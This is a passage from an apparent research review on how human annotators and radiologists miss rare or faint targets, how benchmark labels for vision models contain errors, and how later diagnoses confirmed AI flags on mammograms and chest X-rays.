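Whether annotators wrongly reject or wrongly accept more claims should depend on what they are looking for. Someone checking X-rays for a rare kind of nodule will lean towards "no nodule" and may reject a model's true claim that one is present. Errors in a good model's text are also rare, as the low rejection rate for GPT-5 in HalDec-Bench shows, so someone checking that text for hallucinations will lean towards "no error" and accept more false claims. This is an inference, because none of these experiments asked people to judge written claims, but it suggests that false acceptances could become more common as models improve.

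Feedback can easily reverse a shift in people's willingness to report a target, but it also leads to more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues showed 60 students 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancer pasted in. After each block of trials, they falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people miss 20%. These students then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they also reported more that were not there. They had become more willing to report a cancer, but no better at telling whether one was present. An annotation project that scolds its workers for rejecting true claims could likewise expect them to accept more false ones.

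Making people search more thoroughly has proved difficult. According to Becker and colleagues' review of earlier work, the effect persisted when researchers delayed the response, split the display into two parts, or used an eye tracker to show people where they had not yet looked. It disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of answering "present" or "absent", but it returned when people then had to decide whether that item was a target.

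### Does the same person miss it again?

Li and colleagues devised a simple way to separate random misses from repeatable ones. They showed each person 300 displays of Ts and Ls, half of them with a T, and showed every display twice, mixed in among the others. They then calculated three numbers from the displays with a T:

- P1, the share of targets the person missed the first time
- P2, the share missed the second time
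- P12, the share missed both times

If misses are purely random, missing a target once doesn't change the chance of missing it again, so P12 should equal P1 × P2. If misses are purely repeatable, the person misses the same targets again, so P12 should equal the smaller of P1 and P2.

To estimate a mixture, the researchers assume that a person will always miss a certain share of the targets, d, and will miss each of the others only by chance. This gives

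d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12).

Suppose someone misses 10% of the targets on each of two showings and 4% on both. If all misses were random, the overlap would be 1%. The formula then gives d, the share of targets the person always misses, as (0.04 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.04) = 0.03 / 0.84, or about 0.036. The denominator is the share of targets the person found both times. Of every 100 targets, the person always misses about 3.6 and misses about 6.4 more by chance on any one showing. A second look by the same person would recover six of the ten misses.

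When the letters were white on plain grey, d was not significantly different from zero. People's misses were almost entirely random, so asking the same person again would have caught most of them.

The result changed when the researchers put letters in various shades of grey on a cloudy background that roughly imitated the texture of a mammogram. People missed more targets, and they missed the same ones in both showings clearly more often than chance would predict. Most of these repeated misses involved faint letters, which were harder but not impossible to see, while misses of high-contrast letters remained largely random. A second experiment, which controlled the contrast and position of the targets, gave the same result.

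The formula is a simplification, because a target can be hard to find without being impossible to find. If a person misses each of half the targets 20% of the time and never misses the others, P1 and P2 are 0.10 and P12 is 0.02. This gives d of about 0.012, even though the person doesn't always miss any particular target. A value of d above zero is therefore best read as a sign that misses cluster on certain targets.

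#### What reduced the repeatable misses

Li and colleagues then tried to direct people's attention during the second showing, again with letters on the cloudy background. In one experiment, a yellow dot jumped to a new random place every half second. In another, a large square spiralled out from the centre, and people were told to follow it. Neither reduced the misses. In a third experiment, a small yellow box surrounded every letter, whether T or L. This reduced the repeatable misses but did not significantly change the random ones. People also took longer to answer.

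The boxes did not make any letter sharper, so at least some of the repeatable misses were due to attention. An annotation tool could do something similar by outlining every object or region that a detector finds, without labeling it. But if the detector misses something, such as the dark shape in the window, the tool will not outline it. The alternative, which takes far longer, is to have people inspect the whole image piece by piece, as military analysts used to do by dividing aerial photographs into a grid and marking off each square.

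### Planting known targets

If people miss rare things partly because they do not expect them, planting some may help. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. In one of two blocks, the researchers added 50 displays with known answers, called "probe trials". Half the students got the probes scattered through the block, and every probe contained a T. The others got them together in the middle, with a T in half of them. After each probe, the screen showed whether it had contained a T and circled any that was there. Both arrangements led students to find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, where they got no feedback, and false alarms did not increase.

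The second experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to other targets. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it. When all the probes contained one letter, the students did not improve at all at finding the other.

In the third experiment, students found 75.6% of the rare targets with probes and 68.0% without. Eye tracking suggested that probes helped by leading students to look first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes. Students did not look at more items before giving up. They made fewer search errors with probes, but recognition and decision errors, which the researchers counted together, did not reliably change.

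In the fourth experiment, the share of targets found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Some students received no feedback, but detection of the letter that appeared in most of the probes still improved. This suggests that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. The researchers still recommend feedback, because without it people miss about 30% of the probes and learn nothing from the ones they miss.

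Airports already do something like this with Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The system inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Authorities use the results mainly to train and monitor staff, and screeners who fall below a set standard must take more training. Research cited by Becker and colleagues found that threat detection improved at airports with the system compared with airports without it. The performance data are classified, so it is hard to judge how well the system works now.

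The equivalent for annotators is to mix in probe claims whose truth is already known. The letter experiments suggest that these probes need to be chosen carefully, since probes about faint cats may not help annotators judge claims about faint road signs. If all the probes are false, annotators may come to expect hallucinations and reject more true claims, so the set should include true claims about details that are hard to see.

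### When a computer points to the wrong place

An annotator who reads a model's claim learns where to look or what to look for. Experiments on computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious places in an image, show how such a hint changes a search. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people search for a target among faint letters behind visual noise. One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every display that contained a target and in half of the displays that didn't. When there was a target, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one group ("reliable") and 25% of the time for the other ("unreliable").

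| | No circles | Unreliable circles | Reliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, all displays | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Targets found when the circle marked them | – | 84% | 89% |
| Targets found when the circle marked another letter | – | 62% | 42% |
| Average time to answer "absent" correctly when a circle marked a non-target | 4.4 s (same displays, no circle) | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

Reliable circles helped people find the target overall. But when a reliable circle marked the wrong letter, people found the real target only 42% of the time, compared with 63% with no circles. They had also learned to stop searching sooner. Unreliable circles did not cause this drop, apparently because people kept checking the rest of the display.

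Annotators should be much less likely to wrongly reject a claim that points them to the right place, although people here still denied 11–16% of the circled targets. The letters were hard to tell apart, and some of these errors may have been slips of the finger. But if the model is usually right, annotators who are also supposed to note what a description leaves out may search less carefully and miss more of what it doesn't mention.

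Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, showed 152 students mammograms with a computer's verdict written beside them. The computer was right about two thirds of the time. The students reported more non-existent cancers when the message said that a cancer was present or likely, which amounts to accepting a false perceptual claim. Overall, they also missed more real cancers when the computer had not flagged them. This second effect was stronger when every image carried a verdict, including "Cancer Absent", than when only suspicious images carried a message. In one of the four experiments the effect was reversed, and the researchers could not explain why.

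In an experiment that Moher and colleagues cite, telling people to ignore the computer's marks reduced their reliance on them but did not end it. The same difficulty arises with trained readers in breast-screening studies.

### From volunteers to paid annotators

The people in these experiments are sometimes similar to annotators. Moher and colleagues recruited all but seven of their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and required a record of at least 100 studies with 95% approval. Expertise may also matter less than expected. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, in how rare targets affected their answers.

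Patterson and Kunar argue that students are useful because clinicians have little time to test many designs, and that people with and without medical training search in similar ways. They also note that, unlike clinicians at work, their students saw one image at a time, could not choose how to display it, and had no earlier scans for comparison. Cancers appeared in 10% of the images, far more often than in screening.

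Results don't always carry over, even from searching for letters to searching medical images. Kunar and colleagues found that students who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer rare letters, but a similar pledge made no difference to students searching mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses in the mammogram search. Perhaps looking for cancer already felt serious enough that a pledge added nothing. A worker paid by the item to check captions may be more like the students searching for letters, but nobody tested that.

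The direction of an effect is therefore a safer guide than its size. We can reasonably expect annotators to miss more when errors are rare, and to miss faint details repeatedly. But it would be a mistake to assume that an annotation project will have the 30% miss rate, or any other miss rate, found with these displays.

These experiments are also limited because the researchers generally chose targets that people can recognise once they look at them. Kunar and colleagues, for instance, placed each cancer where someone looking straight at it could clearly distinguish it. Such experiments measure how often people overlook what they could have seen, but they cannot show how annotators would treat a true claim about a detail that no person can make out.

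## Benchmarks labelled again: how often the first annotators were wrong

To find out how often overlooked details lead to errors in the datasets that developers use to judge models, researchers re-examine the images in a published benchmark and count the wrong reference labels. Laboratory searches cannot show how often this happens.

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled POPE, a popular test of whether models report objects that are not there. POPE consists of questions such as "Is there a carrot in the image?" about 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection in which annotators tried to label every object from 80 classes. Each photograph has three "yes" questions, about objects in its COCO labels, and three "no" questions, about objects not in them. Answering "yes" to a "no" question is counted as a hallucination.

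The test has three versions, all with the same "yes" questions. Depending on the version, the "no" questions ask about objects chosen at random, objects common across the dataset ("popular"), or objects that often appear with what is in the photograph ("adversarial"). Two people looked at all 500 photographs again and agreed on a new label for each question: yes, no or ambiguous.

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
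|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same in all versions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Overall, 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. The original annotators had missed people in the background or behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in some coleslaw. POPE would have counted a model's correct report of the carrot as a hallucination.

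The wrong "yes" labels, by contrast, mostly came from annotators mistaking one thing for another, such as a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli, or a kite over someone's shoulder for an umbrella. A model that made the same mistake got credit for it, which is a false acceptance. The ambiguous cases often depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

### One model before and after the corrections

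InternVL2.5-26B, an openly available model, had the best score of 17 models on the random version under the original labels. The table shows how the same answers from this model score under the two sets of labels. The ranks use F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of "yes" answers that are right.

| Version | Counted hallucinations, original labels | Counted hallucinations, corrected labels | Rank, original → corrected |
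|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 111 | 1 → 4 |
| Popular | 229 | 216 | 5 → 12 |
| Adversarial | 361 | 317 | 9 → 13 |

On the random version, the number of counted hallucinations nearly doubled, as it did for most of the models. Only about 5 of the 1,500 "no" labels were wrong, so correcting them could remove very few of the original 60 hallucinations. But the correction also changed about 140 labels from "yes" to "no", and the published totals imply that the model had answered "yes" to between 50 and 75 of those questions. These answers had originally counted as correct because the annotators had also marked the absent objects as present.

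Relabelling added the same 50 to 75 mistakes to the count on the adversarial version, but the total fell by 44, so it must also have removed about 95 to 120 of the original 361 hallucinations. Only 33 "no" labels were wrong, so at most 33 of the removed hallucinations can have become correct answers. The labellers must have judged the rest, at least 60, to be ambiguous.

At most 9% of this model's alleged hallucinations on the adversarial version were therefore clearly true. The share could be higher for a model that makes fewer mistakes. InternVL2.5-78B, a larger model from the same family, had only 112 alleged hallucinations, so the same 33 labels could account for up to 29% of them. These are upper limits because each model may not have answered "yes" to all 33.

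After the corrections, many "no" answers also stopped counting as errors. On the random version, InternVL2.5-78B had answered "no" for 254 objects that the original labels listed as present, but many of these were absent or debatable. Under the corrected labels it missed only 69 objects and rose from 12th place to 3rd.

### The objects that COCO's annotators left out

For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowd workers label 5,000 COCO photographs from scratch. Workers marked everything that might belong to a given class, and later workers saw those marks and added any that were missing. Others drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people then judged what it was. The number of labelled objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Part of the increase comes from a change in convention, because COCO sometimes labels a group of objects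 as one.

Experts then searched 600 of the photographs for every visible object. The original labels had missed 13.1% of these objects, and the new labels still missed 6.1%.

Most of the objects missing from the original labels were small or hard to identify. The new labels include 16,219 objects with no counterpart in the original ones. Only 2,685 of these are at least 40 pixels high and have the agreement of at least about 80% of annotators.

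A miss rate of 13% and an error rate of only 1.7% among POPE's "no" labels can both be right, because POPE's questions are only about whether a class is present at all. If an annotator labels nine people in a crowd and overlooks the tenth, "Is there a person in the image?" still has the right answer. But a model that correctly writes "ten people" would contradict the labels. Correct claims about the number or position of small objects are therefore probably at greater risk of being rejected than POPE's figures suggest.

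Penquitt and colleagues also measured how often a detector's apparent false alarms pointed to real label errors. They used Grounding DINO, a program that finds named objects and draws boxes around them. Of all the detections that the original COCO labels did not support, including many low-confidence ones, only 2% pointed to a label error. Among the more confident detections, the figure was 38% on COCO and 57% on KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Some of these errors were misplaced boxes or wrong names, not missing objects. A project with little money for checking would do well to start with the alleged hallucinations about which the model was most confident.

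KITTI also suggests how incomplete labels affect training. Its original annotators left some areas of the images unlabelled and marked them "don't care". The new labels cover those areas and contain 60% more objects. Three detectors trained on the original labels scored between 65 and 79 points out of 100 against those labels, but only about 27 against the new ones. Three others that could search for any named object held steady or improved, with Grounding DINO rising from 29 to 39. The first three had probably learned to ignore what the annotators ignored. KITTI's annotators omitted these objects on purpose, but a model would presumably also learn to ignore objects that annotators had missed by accident.

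The new labels have their own weakness, because annotators were more likely to choose a name for an object when it was suggested to them. The increase averaged 17 percentage points for kitchen items in COCO, but there was no such effect for KITTI. The students who read a computer's assessment beside a mammogram were also swayed towards the computer's answer.

### Earlier audits of ImageNet

Researchers had already found many errors in ImageNet, which labels each photograph by its main object. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, then asked five crowd workers about each one. The program flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the workers did not support the original label in 2,916 cases, or about 6% of the set. Across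 ten test sets of images, text and sound, the average error rate was 3.3%. Both percentages are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

On the mislabelled images in the same study, larger, more capable models agreed with the annotators' labels more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected labels less often. Burns and colleagues had found the opposite with AI supervisors, but warned that their result might not hold for human ones.

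In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five experts review all 676 answers that were marked wrong when one strong model classified 20,000 ImageNet photographs. In 298 cases (44%), the answer was correct or debatable, or the reference label was faulty. About 40% of the 378 real mistakes were obvious ones that most people would not make.

The 676 answers included 221 that no earlier model had given. For 140 of these, the panel either accepted the answer or found fault with the reference label. A previous expert panel had already rejected most of the remaining 536 answers, but the new panel cleared another 158 after a closer look. Sometimes a single reviewer changed the outcome by noticing evidence that the other four had missed.

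### Two audits of newer models

Two audits from October 2026 found quite different rates. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, an AI judge compared long captions from six models with captions written by people and marked the sentences that conflicted. Two volunteers then checked 150 of the marked sentences against the photographs and found that 139 were wrong, 8 were ambiguous or concerned something partly hidden, and 3 were true. Given the sample size, the real share of true sentences among those marked could plausibly be from 0.4% to 6%.

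Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models on eight benchmarks, looking for questions that a small model answered correctly and a larger model from the same family got wrong. Three of the researchers reviewed 127 of these questions to check whether the larger models had in fact failed. In 20 cases (15.7%), the majority decided that the reference answer was wrong or the question ambiguous.

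Part of the gap exists because the audits counted different things. The 15.7% includes ambiguous questions, and the comparable figure for the captions is 11 of 150 sentences, or 7.3%.

The 15.7% figure is probably too high for the full set of 1,300 questions from which Saxena and colleagues drew their sample. Questions that only the smaller model "got right" should contain more than their share of bad labels, because when a reference answer is wrong, a capable model that answers correctly will appear to fail, while a weaker model may match the reference by making the same mistake as the annotator. Saxena and colleagues also deliberately included extra questions that AI judges had flagged as faulty. GPT-5.4 classified only 2.6% of the full set as faulty or ambiguous, but the human reviewers faulted annotations more often than the AI judges did.

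The two audits also cover different kinds of detail. The caption judge marks a sentence as contradicted only if it conflicts with the human caption, so a sentence about a cat in the window goes unmarked if the caption writer never noticed the cat. The 150 sentences therefore mostly concern things large or prominent enough for a person to describe. In the other audit, the faulty cases were concentrated in benchmarks that require knowledge and in MME, a set of yes/no questions that includes celebrities, landmarks and works of art. On tasks that depended mainly on looking, the reviewers found that nearly all the failures were real. Neither audit provides much evidence about faint details.

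In the caption study, the volunteers also sorted about 100 sentences that had no counterpart in the human captions, taken from the last quarter of one model's captions. Most were filler, but 8% gave correct details that the human writer had not mentioned and 4% gave wrong ones. For a version of the model trained to write more informative captions, the figures were 14% and 5%. The samples are too small to show that training changed these proportions. But in both samples, a rule that treated every unmatched detail as a hallucination would have penalised more true sentences than false ones.

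### When the model reads correctly and the reference does not

Errors in transcribing text are easier to settle, since a second reader can usually tell what a sign or table says. *Masked and Permuted Implicit Context Learning for Scene Text Recognition* (2023) gives an example from a standard test of reading words in photographs. The label was "OPEII", but the last two characters were a single N, so a model that read "OPEN" would have been marked wrong.

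Wrong labels do not explain most reading errors. *SVTRv2* (2024) examined one by one the 3.43% of test words that its model misread. Some of these words were labelled wrongly. Of the rest, 31% involved blurred text, 32% incomplete text and 24% unusual lettering.

Wrong text labels also affect training. In *SELECT*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a program on artificial pictures of words, where the correct text was known. They then used it to search 273,000 real images for labels with added, missing or swapped characters. They deleted the 24,000 most suspect images (8.7%) and trained three reading models on the rest. All three improved slightly, with one reading 89.9% of test words correctly, up from 88.9%. Deleting the same number of images at random did not help, which is indirect evidence that many of the suspect labels were wrong.

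Long documents leave more room for mistakes. MMLongBench-Doc asks 1,082 questions about reports, brochures, financial filings and other PDFs. About a fifth are meant to have no answer in the document, so that a model loses points if it invents one. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, examined questions that one system had answered confidently but for which it had received no points, and found that the system was often right. Zhang changed 106 entries, including:

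- 26 where the recorded answer did not match the document. One gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3%, although the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, a change of −60.3%.
- 16 where the answer was incomplete or left out an equally correct form.
- 14 marked "Not answerable" although the document contained the answer. A system that found it would have appeared to be hallucinating.

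Most of the other changes concerned faulty or ambiguous questions. In some cases the annotator had copied a number from the neighbouring row of a table, which is hard to spot because the number looks plausible. Zhang points out that such errors lower a strong system's score by marking its correct answers wrong, but don't affect a weak system that would have missed those questions anyway. The resulting limit on scores can be mistaken for a limit on the models' ability.

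The share of wrong answers in the benchmark is hard to estimate. Zhang did not check a random sample, and left about 95 counting and listing questions unchanged because nobody could prove the answers wrong, although a capable system disagreed with them. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) had earlier changed 251 questions in the same benchmark and removed 16, about a quarter of the total. Those changes also covered typing errors and vague wording, so a quarter is not the share of wrong answers.

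*PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) describes a more thorough check that covered all 10,000 items in the text-reading benchmark OCRBench v2. The reviewers corrected misread text, form values that had been swapped, and wrong options in mathematics questions. For some reasoning questions, they also allowed several answers instead of requiring one exact string.

### Errors that survive a second look

An audit that starts from disagreements between a model and the labels finds false rejections efficiently but misses errors that the model and the labels share. Checking only the 60 alleged hallucinations of InternVL2.5-26B on the random version of POPE would have missed all of the 50 to 75 absent objects that both the model and the original annotators had reported. Neuhaus and Hein found them because they checked every question. The ImageNet audits and Zhang's corrections started from disagreements, so they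 provide little evidence of how often annotators and models make the same errors.

Checking every label again does not help with details that people cannot see. The second annotators are also human, and they usually work from the same copy of the image. If nobody can see the cat in the dark window, they will also record that there is no cat, and their agreement with the first annotators will make the wrong label look more certain. These audits find only the false rejections that somebody could recognise on a second look. There may be others, but re-annotation cannot show how many.

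Reviewers can sometimes check a label by using information from outside the image. In one ImageNet photograph, the model had reported a taxi, but only the car's yellow colour suggested that it was one. Vasudevan and colleagues recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and searched for pictures of taxis there. They found the same type of car with the same design of licence plate, and marked the model's answer correct.

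## Medical findings confirmed later by diagnosis or records

If a radiologist passes a scan as clear but a model reports a tumour on it, a later diagnosis can show which was right. A real tumour usually grows until doctors find it, take a biopsy (a tissue sample) and record where it was. That record can independently confirm the model's claim, even if every radiologist who looks at the scan again still sees nothing.

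Breast screening suits this kind of check because national programmes X-ray the same women every two or three years, keep the images (mammograms) and can link them to cancer records. Researchers run an AI on mammograms from years ago without giving it the outcome, then compare its flags with the women's later diagnoses. The most informative cases are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screen. These AI systems give each mammogram a score and mark suspicious regions, which amounts to the perceptual claim "there may be a cancer here", but they do not write text as vision-language models do.

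### How many later cancers the AI flagged

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system in this way on mammograms of 115,973 British women, most of them from 2015 and 2016. Over 39 months of follow-up, doctors diagnosed cancer in 2,001 of the women: 876 through the original screening, 336 as interval cancers and 789 at the next screen about three years later.

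The AI flagged 84 of the interval cancers (25.0%) and 25.1% of the cancers found at the next screen. It flagged 6.5% of all the women, so flagging the same number at random would have caught about 22 of the interval cancers. A different system in Norway had a similar advantage over chance. According to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 10% of mammograms with the highest scores included 38% of those that preceded interval cancers, and the top 1% included 8.1%.

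The British results also allow an estimate of how many apparent false alarms were real cancers. The published percentages imply that the AI flagged about 6,800 women in whom the original screening had found no cancer. Doctors diagnosed cancer in about 280 of them within the 39 months, or 4%. Had the researchers used the original screening results as reference labels, they would have counted all 280 flags as mistakes. The AI's sensitivity depends on the same choice. It was 91.3% for the cancers that the original screening had found, but 54.1% with the later ones included. (The first human reader's sensitivity on the full set was 43.7%.)

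### Right patient, wrong place

An AI can flag a woman who is later diagnosed with cancer and still be wrong about what her image shows. It may have marked a harmless spot or responded to something like dense tissue, which raises the risk of cancer anywhere in the breast. Kelly and colleagues therefore checked where the AI had placed its marks. Among the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% and the exact lesion in 58.1%.

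An AI that detected only a woman's general risk would pick the correct breast about half the time. One would expect a figure of 88% if roughly three quarters of the flags were based on something in the correct breast and the rest were guesses (0.76 + 0.24/2 = 0.88). Locating the exact lesion is a stricter test, because a guess would seldom be right. Only two of the five screening services had the exact locations, which staff had marked using later images and biopsy results. If those two are typical, the AI pointed to the right spot in about 15% of all interval cancers.

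Such hits can be much rarer in difficult images. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with earlier breast surgery or metal clips left by a biopsy. The AI gave raised scores to 10 of the 18 mammograms that preceded interval cancers, but it marked the cancer itself in only 3. In the other 7, it marked a different part of the breast.

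Human readers also sometimes flag the correct breast for the wrong reason. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the average sensitivity of 1,258 human readers fell from 87.5% to 83.2% when they had to identify the correct lesion, not just the correct breast. The AI's sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.5%.

### Whether people could see the cancer once they knew

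Once doctors know where a cancer was, they can look at that spot on the earlier mammogram. Similarly, an annotator who missed a cat in a dark window can be shown the window and asked to look again.

In three studies, radiologists who had the later images sorted the earlier ones by what they could see at the site of the cancer. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) covers 120 interval cancers to which an AI had given its highest score. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 interval cancers that were not selected by score, using tomosynthesis images, which show the breast in thin layers. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022) includes earlier mammograms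 of 204 patients in Korea. The table gives the number of cancers in each group and how many of them the AI had marked in the right place.

| Cancers the AI marked correctly | Obvious sign | Faint or unspecific sign | Nothing suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues (highest AI score only) | 13 of 13 | 43 of 51 | 37 of 56 |
| Moshina and colleagues | 5 of 8 | 10 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| Park and colleagues | 27 of 34 | 18 of 33 | not counted |

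Only about 17% of the cancers in the second and third studies were obvious on the earlier image, even to radiologists who knew where to look. The radiologists saw nothing suspicious for 41% of the cancers in the second study and 67% in the third.

The 37 cancers at the end of the first row are the most likely cases of an AI detecting something a radiologist cannot. In 24 of them, the four reviewers found no visible feature, even with the later images and the AI's mark to guide them. Luck probably doesn't explain so many correct marks, although an AI that tended to mark the upper outer part of the breast, where cancers are most common, would be right by chance more often.

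Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, started with 281 women whose cancers were found at screening and selected the 61 whose mammograms from two and four years earlier had both scored in the top 10% on at least one of two AI systems. Four years before diagnosis, one system had marked the site of the later cancer in 26 of 43 cases and the other in 27 of 47. Two radiologists who knew the site saw no feature there in 10 of the 26 and 13 of the 27. These women are not typical, because they were included only if AI had flagged both earlier mammograms.

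Other studies found little sign of such an ability. Moshina and colleagues used a newer version of the software that Koch and colleagues had tested, and it correctly marked just one of the 19 cancers that reviewers could not see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read 242 mammograms that preceded interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing which were which. A third AI system could process only 119 of the 242, because the rest came from incompatible X-ray machines. The radiologists had found signs that warranted further tests in 37 of these 119. The AI gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51.4% of those 37, but to only 13.4% of the other 82, the same rate as for women without breast cancer.

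*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern, though in only 12 interval cancers. The AI gave its highest score to all five cancers that reviewers thought the original readers had missed, and to none of the three with no visible sign. Most of the extra cancers that AI finds in breast screening therefore seem to be ones that people could have seen. There is evidence that AI also detects cancers that people can't see, but it rests on a few dozen cases and may not hold for every system.

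#### How the scoring can hide an AI's advantage

The last cell of the table is empty because Park and colleagues counted any mark by the AI as a false alarm when the radiologists saw nothing on an earlier mammogram, even though every woman in the study later had cancer. There were 12 such false alarms, and some of the marks may have been in the right place. A similar problem arises in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, where five radiologists first read 110 earlier scans without knowing the outcome. All five passed 53 of them as clear. The researchers classed those 53 as showing no cancer and did not look at them again, so they could not tell whether a sign became visible once someone knew where the cancer was.

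Hindsight causes the opposite error. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew the patients were later diagnosed with cancer rated more of the earlier mammograms positive than reviewers who saw the same images during routine work.

In *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Watanabe, Lim and colleagues, 2019), a study paid for by an AI company, two radiologists who knew the diagnoses found signs of cancer on the earlier mammograms of 139 of 317 cancer patients (44%). They judged that 90 of these patients should have been called back for more tests. Seven other radiologists, who did not know the outcomes, then read those 90 patients' mammograms mixed with normal ones. On average they found 51% of the cancers, and the weakest reader found 25%. Visibility in hindsight is therefore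 a poor guide to what a careful annotator will notice. Even a correct flag may not be enough. Xi and Golden (2026) report in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that readers in a companion to the British study overruled 93 correct flags.

### Missed nodules on chest X-rays

Radiologists miss small lumps (nodules) on chest X-rays, where ribs and blood vessels can hide them. In a US lung-screening trial, radiologists missed 8 of 65 nodules and masses, and an AI found 7 of those 8, according to *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*.

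Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, looked for findings that radiologists had missed in everyday work at two Dutch hospitals. Software compared 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' written reports and found 5,289 disagreements. A radiologist employed by the software's maker dismissed all but 47 of them, taking an average of about three seconds each. The hospitals' own radiologists then confirmed 35 as important findings that the reports had left out. Twenty-five of the 35 were nodules, about half of them under a centimetre across.

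The AI may have been right in more than 35 of the 5,289 cases. Some disagreements arose because a report used a summary phrase, such as "known extensive disease", instead of listing each finding. More importantly, the reviewers were looking at the same X-rays as the first radiologists. If a nodule was too faint for the reviewer to see, it ended up among the 5,242 dismissed cases, which the researchers did not compare with later diagnoses. The study counts only the misses that a person acknowledged after a prompt, so its count is a lower limit.

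Imaging Technology News (2026) reported a smaller test that did use later diagnoses. The software read old chest X-rays from patients in whom doctors later confirmed lung cancer by CT (a three-dimensional X-ray scan) and biopsy. The first reader had reported no nodule on these X-rays, and the software flagged 26.7% of them. As with the mammograms, that number means little unless we also know what share the software flags among people who stay healthy. Results also depend heavily on the product. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a comparison of seven systems on chest X-rays, in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%.

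### Signals that no reader could see

Radiologists at least know what a tumour looks like. Some models have extracted facts from medical images that specialists did not know were there.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a model on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Among other things, the model learned to tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. This means that, given random photographs of one man and one woman, it would correctly tell which was which 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

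Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested models' predictions against patients' self-reported race. The models reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. The obvious clues, body-mass index and breast density, did not account for this, as they gave AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61 alone. The models still did well after the researchers filtered X-rays so heavily that a person could no longer recognise the anatomy.

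The researchers could check these claims against patients' records, which listed sex and race independently of the image. They could compare thousands of predictions with the records and calculate how much better the models did than guessing. The recorded facts were also already true when the image was taken, whereas a tumour diagnosed later may have grown in the meantime.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) asked 26 ophthalmologists to judge patients' sex from retinal photographs. The ophthalmologists did no better than chance. Annotators like these, working only from the images, would have accepted true and false claims at the same rate, so their labels would have provided no training signal (J = 0). A rule that treats every unverifiable claim as a hallucination would have counted all the model's correct answers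 as errors.

Later work helps explain both results. Delavari and colleagues studied what their model responded to and confirmed five average differences between the sexes, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men's retinas. The ophthalmologists did clearly better than chance after being taught these differences, so part of the signal had been visible to people who knew to look for it.

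Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way technicians take and process an X-ray affects the models' predictions of race. These settings differed somewhat between racial groups in the datasets, so a model could identify a patient's race correctly partly from the settings rather than entirely from the patient's body.

### The limits of waiting for a diagnosis

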